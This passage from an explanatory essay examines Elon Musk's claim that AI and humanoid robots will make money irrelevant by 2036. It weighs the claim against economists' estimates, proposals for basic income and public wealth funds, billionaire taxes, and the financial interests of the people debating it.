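The more serious criticism is that when a machine does the work, the income goes to its owner, and most people don't own robots or much of the companies that make them. This would apply even if Musk had no shares.

An economy could become much richer while most people became poorer. Suppose it produces 100 units a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of companies, land and machines. Robots then triple output to 300, but workers' share falls from 60% to 10%. Workers now get 30 units, half of what they had, while owners get 270, almost seven times what they had.

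Sharing would be fairly cheap in that economy, at least on paper. An 11% tax on the owners' income would give workers back everything they had lost. A 56% tax would make workers three times as well off as they were at the start, matching the growth in output. Neither rate is unheard of. Whether owners who no longer need workers would agree to pay is a political question.

The investor Vinod Khosla, who shares much of Musk's optimism, replied to the interview that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, Fortune, 2026). In a 2024 essay, Khosla argued that earlier inventions such as the microprocessor made people's brains more productive, while AI replaces them. That could make everyone comfortable, or let a small elite thrive while the rest lose their bargaining power. Khosla has warned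 about such a gap since 2014 and has proposed a universal basic income to close it.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, doubts both halves of the forecast. Moneywise cites his estimate that AI will add only about 1% to the economy by 2035, and his argument in the book *Power and Progress* that technology can create enormous wealth without making most people prosperous. In February 2026, he told Fortune that the United States may need wealth taxes, and that American democracy won't survive if AI destroys jobs and increases inequality.

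Acemoglu's 1% comes from a short calculation he published in 2024. He assumed that about 20% of work tasks are exposed to AI and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating them would cut their cost by about 14%, and 4.6% of 14% is a productivity gain of roughly 0.7%. Extra investment brings the gain in output to about 1%.

The method is sensible for small changes, but the inputs describe the AI of a few years ago and leave out humanoid robots. If AI took over half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give 25%. The formula also can't describe an economy in which robots build more robots, as Musk envisions. By late 2026, the 1% figure was weak evidence against abundance, but Acemoglu's argument about distribution doesn't depend on it.

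In the spring of 2026 Musk wrote on X that cheques from the federal government were "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI", according to BIEN's *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity* (2026). Critics often say that he proposes no way of sharing the gains, which is therefore a little unfair, but he didn't say in the post how large the cheques would be or who would pay for them. Federal cheques would go to Americans, while his medical promise at the White House covered "everyone in the world".

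Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist who advises India's prime minister, responded on X that a universal high income would bankrupt any country that tried it, Moneywise reports. He and Musk mainly disagree about how much robots will produce. Sanyal is right about today's economy, which doesn't produce enough to give everyone a high income. But Musk said at the pay vote that humanoid robots would multiply the world economy by 10, or even 100. World output is now about $15,000 a person, so a tenfold increase would raise it to nearly $150,000. If output rose tenfold while government cheques only quadrupled total spending, average prices would fall by about 60%.

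Others want the public to have a stake in AI. Rajan reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the podcaster Theo Von he used to be excited about a basic income but would now prefer "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wants to take 50% of AI profits for a public wealth fund, according to *Sen. Sanders Wants to Take 50% of AI Profits* (Moran, 2026), a hostile column for the conservative site PJ Media.

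Such a fund would pay very little at first. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, half of a year's profit divided among 270 million American adults would be about $21 each. If AI companies someday made $10 trillion a year, the same half would pay about $18,500. The payments would become large only if Musk turned out to be right, which is useful in a policy that has to work before anyone knows whether he is. People would also already own their share when the jobs disappeared, whereas under Musk's plan they would depend on a future Congress to send the cheques.

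### Free bread and billionaires' taxes

In August 2026, Musk shared a post about ancient Rome, where the number of people receiving free grain rose from 40,000 in 73 BC to 320,000 by 46 BC. The post argued that benefits create dependency and that nobody can then take them away. "They faced the same issues in Ancient Rome," Musk added. Novak found this argument incompatible with Musk's promise of a high income for everyone, and asked why only people in the future should get generous public support. He also mentioned Musk's time running the government's cost-cutting effort, when about 300,000 federal workers left.

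Half of this has a reasonable answer. Rome paid for its grain with taxes and conquest, so somebody had to go without. If robots grew and delivered the grain, the government could give it away without taking it from anyone who had worked for it. So a person can think a benefit is too expensive in 2026 but affordable in 2046.

The other half of the Roman argument, about dependency, counts much more heavily against Musk's own plan. The post warned that handing out a benefit gives political power to whoever controls the distribution. In those figures, the grain dole fed 320,000 people at its height. A universal high income paid by federal cheque would make the whole population depend on the government, with no wages to fall back on. If Musk believes what he shared, he ought to prefer something like Altman's ownership shares.

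Novak goes too far when he also blames Musk for the 2025 budget law, which he says has taken food aid away from about 4 million people. Musk publicly attacked that law, though mainly because it would increase the national debt. Novak's stronger point is that Musk was reportedly planning to spend about $200 million to help elect the party that passed it.

IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Challenges Elon Musk's 'Money Won't Matter' Claim* (2026) reports that Sanders challenged Musk to support a 5% tax on billionaires' wealth if money really won't matter by 2036. Gioino's *Taxing all 938 billionaires at 100%* reports Musk's argument that even taking everything from all 938 American billionaires wouldn't solve a $40 trillion national debt. But Sanders was proposing to give people $3,000 each, not to pay off the debt. Musk's fortune was about $715 billion in late July, according to a Forbes estimate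 that Novak cites. A 5% tax on it would raise about $36 billion, or $132 for every American adult.

Musk could say that he objects to paying a tax, despite expecting money to become worthless, because he wants to keep control of his companies. If he sold shares to pay a 5% tax every year, his 19.9% stake in Tesla would shrink to about 12% in ten years, and he has spent years trying to raise it to 25%. This position is consistent, but it should worry his critics more than greed would, because control of the robots would be what matters in a world where they do the work and money means little.

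On 27 July, Acemoglu proposed a different test, suggesting that Musk pledge to give his fortune, which Acemoglu put at about $1 trillion, to charity by 2036. He said this would establish Musk's belief in AI "with great credibility". Musk replied, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" but didn't explain what he meant, according to Lake (2026) in *A Nobel economist challenged Elon Musk to donate his entire $1T fortune*.

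The idea is clever because only someone who doubted the forecast would expect the pledge to cost a fortune. But nobody could enforce the promise, so a doubter could make it in 2026 and quietly forget about it. And if money is worthless in 2036, the charities will have no use for it either. Someone who was sure of the forecast and wanted to help would give the money away now, while it can still buy things.

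Musk has given little relative to his wealth. His foundation had about $14 billion at the end of 2025, or 2% of the July estimate of his fortune. Lake reports that about three-quarters of its giving in 2024 went to a Texas nonprofit, led by a top aide, that runs a school near his companies. Musk has argued that his businesses are a form of charity. In December 2025, he responded to the investor Ray Dalio's large gift to savings accounts for children by saying there would be "no poverty" in the future. Fortune's *Elon Musk says there will be ‘no poverty’ in the future* (2025) took this to imply that such gifts were almost redundant. This use of the forecast deserves the most suspicion, because even if the prediction about the 2030s is right, children need food and education before then.

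### Jobs in the meantime

Scott Santens, who wrote the BIEN post and has campaigned full-time for a basic income since 2013, thinks the talk of future abundance has accomplished very little. He argues that AI is already hurting workers, citing weak entry-level hiring, unusually high unemployment among recent graduates and early retirements. In April 2026 he launched a public pledge that asks AI leaders to commit a percentage of their income or wealth to basic income trials and similar projects.

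High interest rates and ordinary business caution could also explain some of the weak hiring, and Santens's list doesn't separate these causes from AI. But his complaint about AI leaders is valid even if AI causes only part of the damage, because a worker who loses her job in 2027 would need income during the years before any predicted abundance arrives.

It is harder to accuse Musk of hiding job losses. He has told a British prime minister and a Saudi investment forum that work will become unnecessary, and his post about federal cheques refers to unemployment caused by AI. Few executives have been so blunt, though he was more reassuring at the White House.

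Musk leaves out the period between people losing their jobs and receiving cheques. Lichtenberg reports that Khosla expects about five years of rapid cost-cutting before a decade of falling prices. Cost-cutting mostly means cutting jobs. Falling prices help people who still have an income, but they hurt anyone with a mortgage, because the debt stays the same while wages drop.

People who believe the forecast too early can also lose money. In January 2026, Musk said that people might not need to save for retirement in a decade or two. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) rejected this claim as contrary to basic economics, though she describes herself as an AI optimist and expects the technology to make Americans richer and healthier. Saving $500 a month for ten years at 5% annual interest would produce about $78,000. A worker who stopped saving because of Musk's claim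 would go without that money if he turned out to be wrong, at no loss to Musk.

### What his defenders can point to

People who think Musk is sincere have some good evidence. He predicted abundance for years before Tesla announced a robot. Most of his fortune also depends on robots and AI, and Tesla doesn't let him hedge his shares in the company.

Musk's investment in his own companies is better evidence of his beliefs than talk, but it mainly shows that he expects those companies to become more valuable. His shares gain value if other investors become more optimistic, whether or not anybody ever receives a universal high income. They are much weaker evidence of whether he expects the gains to reach people who own no shares. Such a large stake is a sign of sincerity, but it also biases him by giving him a new reason to encourage other believers.

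At Davos in January 2026, Musk said he wanted his companies to "maximize the probability that civilization has a great future" (World Economic Forum, 2026). He may well mean it, but almost any founder would say something similar, so the statement is weak evidence of his motives.

Others agree with Musk. BIEN reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used Musk's phrase when he told CNN that a "universal high income" may be needed. One commenter under Khosla's post defended Musk by saying that he is usually right in the end, but 10 to 15 years early. By that reasoning, the abundance he forecast by 2036 would arrive between 2046 and 2051, and someone who lost a job in 2027 would wait at least 19 years for it.

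Most of the best-known people in this argument have something to gain from it:

| Person | View | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Khosla | Abundance is achievable if politics allows it | Invests in AI companies, including OpenAI |
| Altman | The public should own a share of what AI creates | Runs OpenAI |
| Hassabis | A universal high income may be needed | Runs Google DeepMind |
| Schrager | AI will make people richer, but they still need to save | Owns an index fund, which she discloses |
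| Acemoglu | Small gains by 2035, and no guarantee of sharing them | His reputation and a book rest partly on this argument |
| Santens | AI leaders should pay for basic income trials now | Campaigns for a basic income full-time |
| Sanders | Billionaires will take the gains unless the law stops them | Wins support by campaigning against billionaires |

Musk has far more money at stake than his critics do. A 1% rise in Tesla and SpaceX shares is worth roughly $10 billion to him, far more than Acemoglu could earn from a book. Columnists such as Ulanoff and Novak also gain a little, since angry articles about Musk attract readers.

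### How much his interest should count

Philosophers call it a circumstantial ad hominem argument to reject a claim because the person making it would benefit. A vaccine may work even though its manufacturer makes money when people believe it does, but it is reasonable to trust the manufacturer less than an independent trial.

Musk gains from predicting abundance, so his prediction should raise a listener's estimate less than an independent expert's would. Suppose a listener thinks abundance has a 30% chance. If an independent expert would predict it 80% of the time when it was coming and 20% of the time when it wasn't, hearing that prediction should raise the listener's estimate to about 63%. Musk might predict it 95% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it weren't, so hearing it from him should raise the estimate only to about 34%.

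These percentages are invented, but other numbers would show the same pattern. As Musk's word becomes less informative, the listener's estimate moves back towards the 30% it was before he spoke. It shouldn't fall below that unless he is *more* likely to predict abundance when it isn't coming than when it is, and it is hard to see why he would be. So critics who catch him promoting Optimus have a good reason to ignore his confidence, but they still need another argument to show that he is wrong. Ulanoff offers one, arguing that robots can't abolish shortages of energy, water and metals, which would be worth investigating whoever had made the forecast.

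Listeners have to rely on Musk most for things he knows and they can't check, such as how well the latest Optimus hand works. They don't need to take his word on the cost of electricity, the history of automation or how tax laws pass, because anyone can study those subjects.

Musk's admissions deserve more trust than his predictions. American courts sometimes accept second-hand testimony when the original statement went strongly against the speaker's interest, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. Musk's remarks to investors that Optimus's hands were a problem and that its parts might wear out fit that description fairly well. So does his statement to The Economist that humans would no longer be in charge of the world by 2036, which is an odd thing to tell customers.

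Other AI executives have similar stakes but say quite different things, so a stake in AI evidently doesn't force anyone to predict a good outcome. Kanchwala reports that some of them spoke about risks and safety measures at the same White House event. Dario Amodei, whose fortune depends on Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

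Cynics say that warnings are advertising too, because a technology that could put millions of people out of work sounds powerful and therefore valuable. They may be partly right, but if promises and warnings both count as advertising, nothing an AI executive says about the future could count as honest, and we can't use the accusation to tell sincere executives from insincere ones. It makes more sense to ask what Amodei and Musk would each lose if people believed them. If lawmakers believe Amodei's warning, they have a reason to restrict his company, whereas Musk's promise is a reason to leave his alone.

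Forecasters with no financial stake can be wrong too. Arab News' *The dangerous illusion of Elon Musk’s cashless AI Utopia* (2026) compares Musk's vision with the Bolsheviks' hopes for a society without money and with predictions from 1930. In 1930, the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who had no commercial stake in his forecast, predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would work about 15 hours a week. American output per person has since risen about sevenfold, which is within his range, but full-time workers still work around 40 hours a week.
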